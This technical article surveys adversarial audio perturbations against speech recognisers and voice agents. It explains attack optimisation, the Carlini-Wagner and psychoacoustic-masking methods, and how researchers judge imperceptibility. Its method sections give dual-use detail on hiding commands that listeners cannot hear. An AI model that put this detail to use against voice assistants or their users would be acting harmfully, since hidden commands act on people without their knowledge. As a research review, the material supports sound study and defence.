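# Adversarial audio perturbations that exploit the limits of human hearing

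## How machines process speech, and what an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model err while the input still seems unchanged or normal to a person. In speech, the input is a recording or a live voice. The model is usually a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, and the error is a wrong transcript. A listener may notice nothing, or only something ordinary, such as room echo.

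The first such work on speech appeared around 2017. Many later methods rely on known limits and tolerances of human hearing. A loud sound hides a quiet one near it, and listeners pay little attention to echoes, small shifts in where a voice comes from, or momentary dips in volume. Whether a perturbation works therefore depends on both the ear and the machine. The machine is easier to describe because engineers designed every stage of it.

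### From sound wave to text

A microphone turns the changing air pressure of speech into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is called a sample. Recognisers commonly work at 16,000 samples a second, so a three-second sentence becomes 48,000 numbers, usually whole numbers between −32,768 and 32,767. In the chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* of their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain that measuring a wave takes at least two samples per cycle, so this rate captures frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. Most of the information in speech lies below 10,000 hertz, and sampling at this rate loses little of it.

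The recogniser then cuts the samples into short, overlapping frames. OpenAI's Whisper, which researchers still use as a point of comparison, uses 25-millisecond frames and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds (Radford, Kim et al., *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Three seconds of speech give about 300 frames of 400 samples each.

For every frame, a Fourier transform computes the sound's energy at each frequency. The recogniser pools these frequencies into bands, 80 of them in Whisper, spaced along the mel scale, a pitch scale on which equal steps sound equally far apart to listeners. A frequency of f hertz corresponds to 1127 × ln(1 + f/700) mels. The lowest 1,000 hertz span 1,000 mels, while the range from 7,000 to 8,000 hertz spans only about 138, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. The recogniser then takes the logarithm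 of the energy in each band. The frames are placed side by side to form a mel spectrogram, here a grid of 300 columns by 80 rows, which shows how the frequencies in the sentence change over time.

Engineers modelled this front end coarsely on the ear. It copies the ear's spacing of pitch and compression of loudness, but it has no step that discards faint sounds a person couldn't hear over louder neighbouring ones.

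A neural network with two parts, an encoder and a decoder, then turns the columns into text. Whisper's encoder first halves the number of columns, so that each covers 20 milliseconds, and turns them into vectors that represent the sounds in context. The decoder writes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the encoder's output and the text so far.

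An older design, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), assigns a probability to each letter and to a blank symbol in every frame. Decoding merges adjacent repeated letters and then removes the blanks, so "a a b blank blank b" becomes "abb". Many sequences of letters and blanks can produce the same text, and the probability of that text is the sum of their probabilities.

Current recognisers combine these parts with large language models. The system in Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) uses CTC to produce a first draft, and a language model, connected to the encoder by a small adapter, writes the final text. It was trained on tens of millions of hours of speech, some of it with added noise or passed through simulated rooms, which matters for any perturbation that imitates a room. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) describes a language model that needs no encoder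 and takes the mel spectrogram directly. It gets 7.12% of words wrong on average, compared with 6.97% for a version with a trainable encoder.

### Voice agents with and without a transcript

A voice agent is software that answers spoken questions or carries out spoken requests. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes several ways to build one. In a chained pipeline, a recogniser transcribes the speech, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The developer can store the transcript or check it before the language model responds. Alternatively, a single model can interpret the audio, decide what to do and answer in speech.

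An audio-language model is a large language model that takes sound as input, without a separate transcript. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the typical design into an acoustic encoder, a projector that maps the encoder's output into the language model's representations, and the language model itself.

In the chained pipeline, only words reach the language model, so a perturbation has to change the words. An audio-language model also receives tone of voice, background sound and whatever else the encoder lets through. Luo and colleagues argue that this richer, continuous signal gives attackers more to work with. Attacks that exploit it have their own research literature.

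### Decibels, error rates and echoes

The decibel (dB) expresses a ratio on a logarithmic scale. For two powers, it is ten times the base-10 logarithm of their ratio, so 10 dB means ten times the power, 20 dB a hundred times, and 3 dB roughly double. Power grows with the square of amplitude, the height of the wave, so 20 dB also means ten times the amplitude.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the original speech divided by the power of the perturbation, expressed in decibels. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. At an SNR of 20 dB, the perturbation has one hundredth of the power of the speech.

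The word error rate, which measures the damage to the transcript, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a recogniser transcribing a 13-word utterance from a telephone call got six words wrong, added three and dropped one, for an error rate of 10/13, or 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count.

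The recent systems compared in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) have error rates between 1.15% and 1.96% on clean recordings of people reading audiobooks. Conversation is much harder. Jurafsky and Martin give an error rate of 25.5%, from 2023 or 2024, for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

Word error rate counts a lost "the" the same as a lost name. It also counts harmless differences of formatting. Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text before the comparison cut the rate by up to half on several datasets. Someone trying to keep a conversation private would want to know how much of the meaning survives, and a rise in word error rate is only a rough guide to that.

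The last tool is convolution, which adds a room's echoes to dry speech. A room impulse response is the sound that a single click produces in the room, including the echoes. In a very simple room, a click of height 1 might produce 1, 0, 0.5, which is the direct sound, then silence, then one echo at half strength. Each sample of speech produces its own scaled copy of that response, and the copies add up, so the samples 2, 4, 1 become 2, 4, 2, 2, 0.5. A real response is thousands of samples long. An echo that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds, or 160 samples, later.

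A perturbation can be additive or convolutional. An additive perturbation adds a signal δ to the original waveform x, giving x + δ. A convolutional perturbation filters the original with a response r, written x * r, which adds delayed and scaled copies of the original. Comparing the two by signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) gives very different results from comparing them by ear. A single echo at half amplitude lowers the SNR to about 6 dB, a very large change by that measure, but a listener may notice only what sounds like a hard-walled room.

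### The optimisation problem

Nearly all the methods in this field solve some version of one problem. Let f be the model, y the output that the designer of the perturbation wants, ℓ a loss that is small when the model favours y, D a measure of how audible the change is, and ε the limit on it. Then the task is to choose δ so as to

minimise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) subject to D(x, δ) ≤ ε.

A typical loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.1 when it is 90%. For a convolutional perturbation, the search is over the filter r, and x * r replaces x + δ.

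The method for computing a perturbation comes from neural network training, as Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*. During training, backpropagation computes how the loss would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights. To make a perturbation, an attacker freezes the weights and computes how the loss would change if each audio sample changed slightly. The attacker then repeatedly moves the samples a little in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping δ within its limit. Backpropagation can reach the raw samples because every stage, including the spectrogram, is a function with a slope that backpropagation can use.

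A targeted perturbation is designed to cause one chosen wrong output, while an untargeted one is designed to cause any wrong output. For an untargeted perturbation, the attacker replaces y with the correct transcript and makes the loss as large as possible. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) added untargeted perturbations to audiobook recordings at an SNR of 20 dB and raised a recogniser's word error rate from about 2% to 35.6%. To simulate an attack on live speech, they based each perturbation on only the opening of the recording.

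Perturbation methods also differ in how much the attacker needs to know about the model. White-box methods use the model's parameters, which backpropagation requires. Black-box methods work without the parameters. They either send the model many queries and observe its outputs, or build the perturbation on a substitute model in the hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Perturbations often transfer between image models, but *SoK*, a 2020 overview of attacks on speech systems by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, reported that gradient-based perturbations almost never transferred between speech recognisers. They failed to transfer even between two copies of one recogniser trained separately on the same data with the same settings and random seed. That result concerns the recognisers of 2020, but it explains why success against a model with open parameters may be little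 evidence that an attack would work on a commercial service.

A perturbation can be computed separately for each recording or once for use on many. The second kind, called a universal perturbation, suits live use because nobody can optimise against a sentence that the speaker has not finished. Xie and colleagues point out that a universal perturbation can exploit only weaknesses common to speech on average, and must ignore those specific to a particular sentence.

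### Carlini and Wagner's targeted examples

Before 2018, attackers who wanted a recogniser to transcribe words they had chosen had to synthesise new audio, such as noise-like commands or ultrasound. Houdini, the best method for altering existing speech, could only make a recogniser output phrases that sounded similar to the original, and its creators concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech than on images.

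Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, overturned that conclusion. They attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser, with full access to its parameters. They took 100 recordings from a public collection and gave each ten wrong target sentences chosen at random. In all 1,000 attempts, the transcription matched the target letter for letter. On average, the perturbation's peak amplitude was 31 dB below that of the speech, or about one thirty-fifth as high. For 95% of the examples, it was between 15 and 45 dB below. Each extra character in the target required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. The method also made the recogniser transcribe clips of classical music as speech, with perturbations 20 dB below the music.

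The search had to be iterative. For images, a single step along the slope of the loss is often enough, which some researchers take as a sign that networks are almost linear near any given input. For speech, Carlini and Wagner found that one step could make the transcript wrong but never produced a chosen transcript, because the loss fell at first and then levelled off.

Their examples were also fragile. A little random noise could stop an ordinary one from working, and none worked over the air, meaning played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. Examples designed to withstand noise had to be about 10 dB louder, and those designed to withstand MP3 compression about 15 dB louder.

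They also found that a perturbation more than 45 dB quieter than the speech could make the recogniser transcribe nothing, whatever the phrase. That is about a fifth of the average amplitude needed to produce a chosen sentence. This result matters as much to people protecting their own speech as to attackers. Both use the same technique, but someone who wants a voice assistant to carry out an order needs particular words, while someone who wants to keep a call out of a searchable archive needs only wrong words or none, which is easier. However, the person protecting a call usually has to do so as they speak, against a recogniser whose parameters are secret.

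Carlini and Wagner expected a small enough perturbation to be imperceptible, and described theirs as nearly inaudible. They capped the size of the largest sample in δ. Schönherr and colleagues criticised this rule because it was borrowed from work on images, where it caps the change to any one pixel, and does not account for how people hear. Under such a cap, the optimiser adds noise at much the same level throughout the clip. A loud vowel may mask that noise, but it is audible during pauses as a faint, steady hiss.

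In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) measured how noticeable the 2018 method's perturbations were. They recruited 80 people online to listen through headphones. When asked whether a single clip contained background noise, 66% said yes for examples made by the 2018 method, compared with 19% for unaltered recordings. When given the original and the altered version together, listeners identified the original 82% of the time. They could replay the clips and heard many in a row, so a casual listener would probably notice fewer. Qin and colleagues' new method kept the optimisation but replaced the cap on the perturbation's size with the masking threshold, the level below which a louder sound nearby makes another sound inaudible.

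## What it means for a change to be imperceptible

Qin and colleagues got different results for the same kind of audio because hearing noise in a single clip is a different task from picking the original out of a pair. Papers on adversarial audio call a change "imperceptible" based on either task, and sometimes on weaker evidence. They use the word for at least five different claims.

A change is undetectable if listeners cannot tell the altered recording from the original even when they compare the two directly. It is unnoticed if someone who hears only the altered version finds nothing odd. It is plausible if listeners notice it but attribute it to a natural cause, and tolerable if they notice it but keep listening. The last test is only whether the speech remains intelligible. A clear echo on one person's voice during a phone call fails the first two tests but may pass the others.

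| Claim | Does the echo pass? | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable | No. Anyone who can switch the echo on and off will hear it. | ABX or another forced choice |
| Unnoticed | Probably not, if the echo is clear. | "Did you hear anything unusual?" after one clip |
| Plausible | Yes. Speakerphones and bare rooms produce echoes. | Ratings of naturalness, or listeners' own explanations |
| Tolerable | For two minutes, yes. For an hour's meeting, perhaps not. | Opinion scores |
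| Intelligible | Yes, unless the echo is strong enough to blur the words. | Transcription |

A change that listeners cannot detect also passes the other four tests, but passing one of those four does not guarantee passing the others. A howl of feedback is plausible but intolerable, while a faint steady tone may be tolerable even though nobody can explain it. Which test matters depends on the use. A caller protecting their own words can add an echo if the other person will tolerate it, but someone playing a hidden command in a stranger's kitchen needs a sound that the stranger won't wonder about.

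*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can verify strict imperceptibility, because a test would have to cover every combination of equipment, volume, background noise and listener training. It also argues that attackers need only a recording that sounds plausible in its setting. In the paper's study of voice authentication, the kind that banks use by phone, 119 online workers heard six labelled examples and then rated 30 clips as normal, abnormal or unsure. An ordinary song is out of place on a line where a customer should be speaking, and the workers rated commands hidden in songs abnormal about 94% of the time. They rated two quieter attacks normal nearly as often as clean recordings, within five percentage points.

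The workers also rated 30% of randomly chosen unaltered recordings and 46% of noisy ones abnormal, and these baselines are needed to interpret the ratings of the altered clips. The instructions given to listeners matter too. *GhostPrefix* (2026) mixed adversarial sounds with traffic, alarms and door knocks, and told 20 listeners that everything was a normal everyday recording. This is a fair test of whether unsuspecting people become suspicious, but it is a poor guide to how wary people would respond.

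### Direct comparison and the trouble with null results

In an ABX test, a listener hears two clips, A and B, one original and one altered. A third clip, X, is a copy of one of them, chosen at random, and the listener has to say which. ABX is a forced-choice test, meaning "I don't know" is not allowed, so someone who hears no difference will be right half the time.

Suppose a listener gets 12 right out of 16. Sixteen guesses can turn out in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 equally likely ways, and 2,517 of those contain 12 or more correct answers, so a listener who is only guessing scores 12 or better 3.8% of the time. That is under the conventional 5% limit, so the researcher reports that the listener heard a difference. Eleven correct would not be enough, because guessing produces at least that many 10.5% of the time.

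If the listener gets only 10 of the 16 trials right, the change may still be audible. Many reports of listening tests wrongly conclude that it isn't. A table by Leventhal, reprinted in the hi-fi magazine Stereophile, gives the risk of missing a real difference. A listener who would be right 60% of the time in the long run gets fewer than 12 right in 83% of 16-trial tests, and one who would be right 70% of the time does so in 55% of them.

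A listener who is right 60% of the time, and who guesses whenever they miss the difference, really hears it in one trial out of five, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Over a long call, that listener has many chances to notice something. With 100 trials and a pass mark of 59 correct answers, the risk of missing this listener is still 38%, though the risk of missing the 70% listener drops below 1%.

A listening test can support a claim of inaudibility only if the researcher chooses a ceiling, such as 60% correct answers, and shows that the listeners' true rate is probably below it. If the listeners are guessing, about 150 trials give an 80% chance of showing this.

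Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, ran 36 ABX trials at each of three loudness levels. They used recordings of one-word commands and perturbations that each worked on many recordings of the same word. Listeners were right 97.2% of the time for quiet recordings, 91.7% for medium ones and 55.6% for loud ones. Vadillo and Santana concluded that listeners could not distinguish the altered loud recordings from the originals. But their 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 38% to 72%, and a listener who was right 72% of the time would be hearing the difference in 44% of trials and guessing in the rest. The 36 trials also came from only six people, so the average could mask one listener with unusually sharp hearing.

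*Hearing's Blind Spots* (2026) reports an even smaller test, of deletions from synthetic speech, and interprets it more cautiously. The author, who was the only listener, did six trials at each level of deletion and scored five out of six at the mildest level but one out of six at the next. Scores this inconsistent are mostly luck, and the author drew no conclusions from them. As a check, the test also included clips with a more obvious kind of damage. The author identified all six, which showed that the listener could hear at least that much damage on the equipment used.

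In another common design, listeners judge whether two clips are the same or different. A further difficulty here is that cautious people say "same" unless they are sure, while others hear differences between identical clips. For one set of perturbations, Qin and colleagues' listeners picked out the original 89% of the time, but called the two clips different only 71% of the time. Identical pairs help measure how often people report differences that don't exist. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) included nine identical pairs among the 30 played to 35 people.

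Researchers can also vary the strength of a change to find the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that listeners detect at a stated rate above chance. In forced-choice tests that rate is often 75%, halfway between chance and a perfect score. A change slightly below this threshold is therefore still audible some of the time.

The International Telecommunication Union, which sets standards for telephony and broadcasting, has a procedure for testing differences this small. Its *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) calls for expert listeners who first train on the material they will grade. They can switch between versions almost instantly, because memory for sound is unreliable over longer gaps. The original is always available, and the clips to be graded include a hidden copy of it. Twenty listeners are often enough, but changes that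 are almost inaudible need more. Strictly speaking, the result holds only for the people in the test.

Studies of adversarial audio rarely run listening tests this way. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) used 25 colleagues and friends as listeners, and its online player displayed a small picture of each waveform, which may have given them a visual clue. Tests with untrained listeners can show whether the public would notice a change, but they can't show that nobody can detect it.

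### Opinion scores and transcription

In an opinion test, listeners grade recordings, usually from 1 to 5, and the average grade is the mean opinion score. ITU (1990) sets out two such scales. The quality scale runs from "excellent" to "bad", and the impairment scale runs from "imperceptible" through "perceptible, but not annoying" to "very annoying". A recording can earn "good" for quality even when every listener has heard the change, so a high quality score is evidence that people tolerate a perturbation but little evidence that they can't hear it.

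A single overall grade also mixes different kinds of damage. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) used separate grades for sound quality, content and similarity of voice. One attack it tested scored 3.32 for content but 1.66 for voice. People could still follow much of what the speaker said, but the voice no longer sounded like the same person's.

In a MUSHRA test, listeners grade several versions of a recording together, including the unlabelled original and a deliberately poor version that anchors the bottom of the range. *Dompteur* (2021), which describes a defence meant to force attackers to make audible changes, used this test to rank attacks on the defended and undefended systems. Vadillo and Santana point out that engineers mainly use MUSHRA for medium-sized impairments and that other tests exist for small ones.

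Intelligibility is the easiest claim to test, and its test is the easiest to pass. Listeners write down the words they hear, and the researcher compares their errors on altered and unaltered speech. In *SirenAttack* (2019), listeners recognised 92% of altered one-word commands, against 93.5% of unaltered ones. The paper treats the attack as stealthy, although 38.5% of listeners thought the altered clips a little noisy and another 10.5% thought them noisy.

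Vadillo and Santana asked the same 18 people several of these questions, so the answers can be compared directly. Listeners misidentified four of 106 altered commands and nine of 110 unaltered ones, so the perturbations did not make the commands harder to understand. But listeners gave one of the top two grades for naturalness to 65.5% of the unaltered clips and only 33% of the altered ones. For quiet recordings, 87% of the altered clips received one of the bottom two grades, which meant that the listener suspected an artificial sound. For loud recordings, the altered clips scored slightly better than the originals.

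### Yakura and Sakuma's listening test

Carlini and Wagner's examples had all failed over the air. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, made examples that worked over the air by simulating room echoes and the noise of recording while they optimised the perturbation. They hid each of three short phrases in each of two four-second clips, one from a Bach cello suite and one from a pop song. DeepSpeech transcribed all six results as the chosen phrase in all ten playings, both through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone and over FM radio. The perturbations were loud, with SNRs from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, where the perturbation has about 95% as much power as the music.

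For each example, Yakura and Sakuma had 25 people recruited online listen three times and answer a question after each listening. They first asked whether the listener had heard anything abnormal. They then revealed that the clip contained a voice and asked what words, if any, the listener had heard. Finally, they showed eight phrases and asked which one was in the clip.

Depending on the example, 32% to 56% of listeners heard something abnormal, or 66 out of 150 answers in all. Nobody wrote down the hidden phrase. Even when given a list of eight phrases, 64% to 76% said they could not tell which it was. The others chose correctly six times out of 46, or 13%. Picking at random would give 12.5%, so they were almost certainly guessing.

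Yakura and Sakuma concluded that their examples were "almost unnoticeable to humans", which doesn't fit with 44% of the answers reporting something abnormal. The test does support plausibility, since listeners described fuzzy music, heavy compression, birds in the background and a "bad Skype connection". It also supports a claim outside the usual five, that listeners couldn't make out the hidden message, which an attacker may care about more than the noise.

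The study reported no answers for the unaltered clips, so it is hard to say how much of the 44% the perturbation caused. Some listeners report noise even in clean speech, as 6% did when Qin and colleagues tested their more robust perturbations. The example with the higher SNR also drew more complaints, from 44% of listeners at 13.4 dB compared with 32% at 11.8 dB. With only 25 listeners per example, that difference could be chance.

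### What the metrics measure

Listening tests are too slow to score a change at every step of an optimisation, so researchers use formulas to estimate how audible it is. They often report these estimates as evidence in place of results from listeners.

SNR compares only the power of the speech and the perturbation. Changing the sign of every sample in a speech waveform x is equivalent to adding a perturbation of −2x. This perturbation has four times the power of the speech, giving an SNR of −6 dB, but listeners hear essentially no difference. *TransferBreaker* (2026) kept its perturbations at an SNR of 27 dB, or about one five-hundredth of the power of the speech, but notes that a faint hiss may be audible in the pauses.

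Pauses also explain much of what Vadillo and Santana found. They first measured their perturbations as Carlini and Wagner had, by comparing the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the whole recording. For nearly every command, about 90% or more of the recordings met the limit that earlier papers had accepted, 32 dB below the speech. Yet listeners caught these same perturbations in over 90% of trials with quiet and medium recordings. When Vadillo and Santana measured average levels outside the spoken word, the perturbation was less than 20 dB below the background in about half the cases. A later version of the study with 36 people reached the same conclusion about conventional metrics, according to the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning* (2021).

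PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) goes further than SNR by predicting how listeners would rate the altered recording, on a scale from −0.5 to 4.5. It lines up the original and altered recordings in time, converts both into estimates of perceived loudness, and bases the score on the differences. The ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) described it for narrowband telephone calls, and it remained a standard until the ITU deleted it on 5 January 2024. ITU (2023) explained that PESQ was unreliable when a system stretches time, fills in lost packets or keeps adjusting the volume, all of which internet calls do. A perturbation made of brief dips in volume also keeps adjusting the volume, so a good PESQ score is little evidence that listeners won't notice it.

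The ITU now points to a newer family of standards, P.863. These cover a wider range of frequencies, but their scores cannot measure whether a sound is plausible, because the models do not take its source into account. The scope note for one of the standards, reproduced by GlobalSpec, gives the example of footsteps. A listener recognises them as natural, but the model treats them as interruptions and lowers the score.

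Short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) estimates whether people will understand the words. It compares how the energy in each frequency band rises and falls in the original and the altered speech, over stretches of about 0.4 seconds, and gives a score close to 1 when the patterns match. Noise can be obvious without disturbing those patterns. In *SceneGuard*, Sang and Liu (2025) added audible airport, street and park noise to recordings to protect the speakers from voice cloning, and got a STOI of 0.986, slightly higher than the 0.97 that *TransferBreaker* reports for its faint hiss. STOI measures correlation, so 0.986 does not mean that listeners would understand 98.6% of the words, although Sang and Liu describe it as 98.6% intelligibility.

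Another approach is to train a network on listeners' judgements. For *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences*, Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) asked online workers whether pairs of recordings were exactly the same or different. The recordings were altered with noise, reverberation, compression, dropouts and other changes. After each answer, software estimated the listener's just-noticeable difference and set the next alteration near it, because the network would have learned little from very large or very small changes. A fifth of the pairs were obviously different, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got one of these wrong, which left about 55,000 judgements. The trained network assigned each pair of recordings a distance that predicted listeners' answers. This distance is differentiable, so an optimiser can use it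 directly.

The results depended on the type of recording. For recordings that differed subtly at high frequencies, the learned metric matched listeners' judgments of which of two versions was closer to the original 88% of the time. PESQ matched them 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. On recordings with the mixed alterations used to gather the training data, PESQ matched listeners 86% of the time and the learned metric 72%. The learned metric was trained on judgments from people listening for differences, so its distances bear on whether a change is detectable, not on whether a caller who heard an echo would ignore it.

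Attackers adopted the metric quickly. *FoolHD* (2020) reported it alongside PESQ as evidence that perturbations against speaker identification were imperceptible. But a learned metric is also a neural network, so it can be vulnerable to adversarial examples, as the recogniser is. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* showed that small perturbations substantially shifted the scores of a network that rates speech without needing the original. Training the network on such examples reduced the shift by more than half. If an attacker optimises against a learned metric, the search may find sounds that score well but that people can plainly hear. It is safer to make the perturbation using one metric and then test it on listeners.

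No learned metric has become the standard for adversarial speech. In October 2026, *TransferBreaker* still relied on SNR, STOI and PESQ, nearly three years after the ITU withdrew PESQ. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) supported its claim of imperceptibility with a correlation of 0.97 between the mel spectrograms of one original recording and its altered version. Recognisers work from much the same spectrogram, and the one in this example still got the words wrong, so a high correlation can hide important differences.

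Some recent studies have returned to testing with human listeners, on a larger scale. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026) used ratings from 112 students, who scored the audibility of noise on a scale from 1 to 7 while listening at a fixed volume through headphones or loudspeakers. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) collected ratings from 200 volunteers on 18,000 pairs of music clips, compared existing metrics with those ratings and trained a new metric. Sang and Liu write that there is still no common metric for speech perturbations that matches human perception.

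## Hiding sound beneath louder sound

Someone running a tap may not hear a quiet voice from the next room, although the voice reaches their ears as strongly as before. The louder sound masks the quieter one. Audio engineers have relied on this effect since the early 1990s, when they designed the MP3 format to save space by discarding detail that other sounds would cover. Louder sounds can mask an adversarial perturbation in the same way, so that the listener doesn't hear it but the recogniser still processes it.

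### Thresholds, critical bands and masking

Even in silence, people hear a sound only if it exceeds a certain level, the absolute threshold of hearing. Sound levels use a decibel scale whose zero is close to the faintest 1,000-hertz tone that a healthy young adult can hear. The threshold depends strongly on frequency. Qin and colleagues calculated it with a standard formula, in which f is the frequency in thousands of hertz:

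threshold in quiet = 3.64 × f^(−0.8) − 6.5 × exp(−0.6 × (f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 × f⁴

The formula gives a threshold of about 23 dB at 100 hertz, 3 dB at 1,000 hertz and −5 dB at 3,300 hertz, where hearing is most sensitive. The last term grows quickly at high frequencies and raises the threshold to 66 dB at 16,000 hertz.

The inner ear splits sound by frequency. Each place along the cochlea, a coiled tube filled with fluid, responds to a limited range of frequencies, and sounds that fall within the same range compete with each other. These ranges are the critical bands. The Bark scale measures frequency in critical bands, with 24 of them between 20 and 16,000 hertz:

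Bark value = 13 × arctan(0.76 × f) + 3.5 × arctan((f/7.5)²)

One Bark covers about 160 hertz near 1,000 hertz and about 1,300 hertz near 7,500 hertz. The scale therefore resembles the mel scale that recognisers use.

A loud sound hides quieter ones in its own critical band and, to a lesser extent, in neighbouring bands. It hides more above its own frequency than below it, and the effect reaches further upwards as the sound gets louder. A loud hum, for example, can hide much higher sounds.

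Masking also extends in time. After a loud sound stops, fainter ones stay hard to hear for up to about 200 milliseconds. A loud sound also masks fainter ones just before it starts, but only for the last few milliseconds, perhaps 20 at most. Most of the methods below model masking in frequency and treat time crudely or not at all. *Disappeared Command* (2022) used masking in both frequency and time to look for the part of a recording best suited to hide a perturbation.

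### From a spectrum to a masking threshold

The usual model comes from MP3 encoding. It turns a recording into a threshold for every frequency in every frame, in four steps.

1. The program cuts the recording into short, overlapping frames and computes the level at each frequency. A file doesn't record how loudly anyone will play it, so the program has to assume a volume. Qin and colleagues scaled the spectrum so that its strongest component was at 96 dB.
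2. It finds the maskers. A tonal masker is a sharp peak, such as one harmonic of a vowel. A noise masker combines energy spread over a range of frequencies, as in the hiss of an "s". The program drops any masker that is below the threshold in quiet, or that has a stronger one close by.
3. It applies a spreading function to each masker, which describes how the masking weakens with distance on the Bark scale.
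4. It adds up the contributions of all the maskers and the threshold in quiet. The addition uses power, not decibels, so two maskers that each set a threshold of 40 dB produce a combined threshold of 43 dB.

Noise masks other sounds more than a tone of the same level does. Qin and colleagues treated every masker as a tone, which lowered their masking threshold and made perturbations kept below it less likely to be heard.

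Suppose a frame contains a single tone of 70 dB at 1,000 hertz, or 8.5 Bark. In the version of the model that Qin and colleagues used, the threshold at the tone's frequency is 61.6 dB, which is 6.025 + 0.275 × 8.5, or about 8.4 dB, below the tone. The threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies and by 27 − 0.37 × (70 − 40) = 15.9 dB per Bark towards higher ones.

| Frequency | Distance from the masker | Threshold set by the masker | Threshold in quiet |
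|---|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz | 1.0 Bark below | 34.4 dB | 4.0 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 0 | 61.6 dB | 3.4 dB |
| 1,170 Hz | 1.0 Bark above | 45.4 dB | 2.8 dB |
| 1,500 Hz | 2.7 Bark above | 18.9 dB | 1.7 dB |

According to the model, a second tone of 40 dB at 1,170 hertz would be inaudible here, although in silence it would be 37 dB above the threshold of hearing. The same tone at 850 hertz would be audible.

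A recogniser would still register a 1,170-hertz tone masked by a louder one at 1,000 hertz. Whisper's frequency bands are narrow enough that the two tones fall a few bands apart, so its front end measures them separately. Because the front end works with logarithms, raising a masked band from 20 to 40 dB changes the network's input as much as raising a loud band from 60 to 80 dB. However, designers can build recognisers that discard masked sound, as the defence in *Dompteur* does.

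### The attacks of 2018 and 2019

Once a program has the threshold, it must search for a perturbation that works and stays below that threshold. Schönherr and colleagues did this by scaling the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change at each frequency in each frame would affect the transcript. They multiplied it by factors between 0 and 1. The main factor was high where the perturbation was far below the threshold and fell to 0 where no room was left, so later changes went mostly to frequencies and frames that could still hide them. They could also let the perturbation exceed the threshold by a chosen number of decibels. Before the search, their program found the timing of the target sentence that best fitted the sounds already in the recording.

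They attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser popular with researchers, with full access to its parameters and by feeding it audio files directly. When they ignored the thresholds, the word error rate against the target text was only 1.43%, but the added noise was plain to hear. With the thresholds and an allowance of 20 dB, the error rate rose to 64.29%, and fitting the timing brought it down to 36.43%. With no allowance, it exceeded 100%. The best result, 98 exact transcripts in 100 attempts, came from a longer search with an allowance of 40 dB, so it is weak evidence about perturbations that stay below the threshold.

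Scaling the gradient also doesn't guarantee that the perturbation stays within the limit. Even with no allowance for exceeding the threshold, perturbations in speech exceeded it by about 3 dB on average, compared with 10 dB when the search didn't account for hearing. One reason is that changing one frequency also affects its neighbours.

In the first of two listening tests, 22 people in a soundproof room typed what they heard through headphones. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the original recordings and 12.61% for the altered ones, and nobody made out the hidden sentences. Listeners recognised no speech even when they heard the perturbation alone. In the second test, a MUSHRA comparison, 27 listeners rated clips of speech, music and birdsong. They preferred the versions made with the thresholds, which reduced the noise, to those made without. But they usually rated the originals higher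 still, so most of the changes were detectable in a direct comparison. Only one set of birdsong clips often scored about as well as its original.

Qin and colleagues left the gradient alone and added a penalty to the loss:

ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + α × average over k of max(0, L(k) − θ(k))

L(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, θ(k) is the masking threshold of the original recording at that frequency, and α is the weight of the penalty. Suppose that at four frequencies the perturbation is 10 dB below the threshold, 3 dB below, 2 dB above and 4 dB above. The penalty is (0 + 0 + 2 + 4)/4 = 1.5. Moving further below the threshold doesn't reduce the penalty, so the search can make the perturbation as loud as the threshold allows. In practice the researchers measured the excess as power, because logarithms made the search unstable.

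The penalty worked badly when applied from the start, because the search had to fool the recogniser and bring a large perturbation under the threshold at the same time. The first stage therefore left out the penalty and searched for a fairly small perturbation that produced the target transcript. The second stage removed the cap on the perturbation's size and added the penalty. The program increased α while the attack was succeeding and reduced it when the attack failed.

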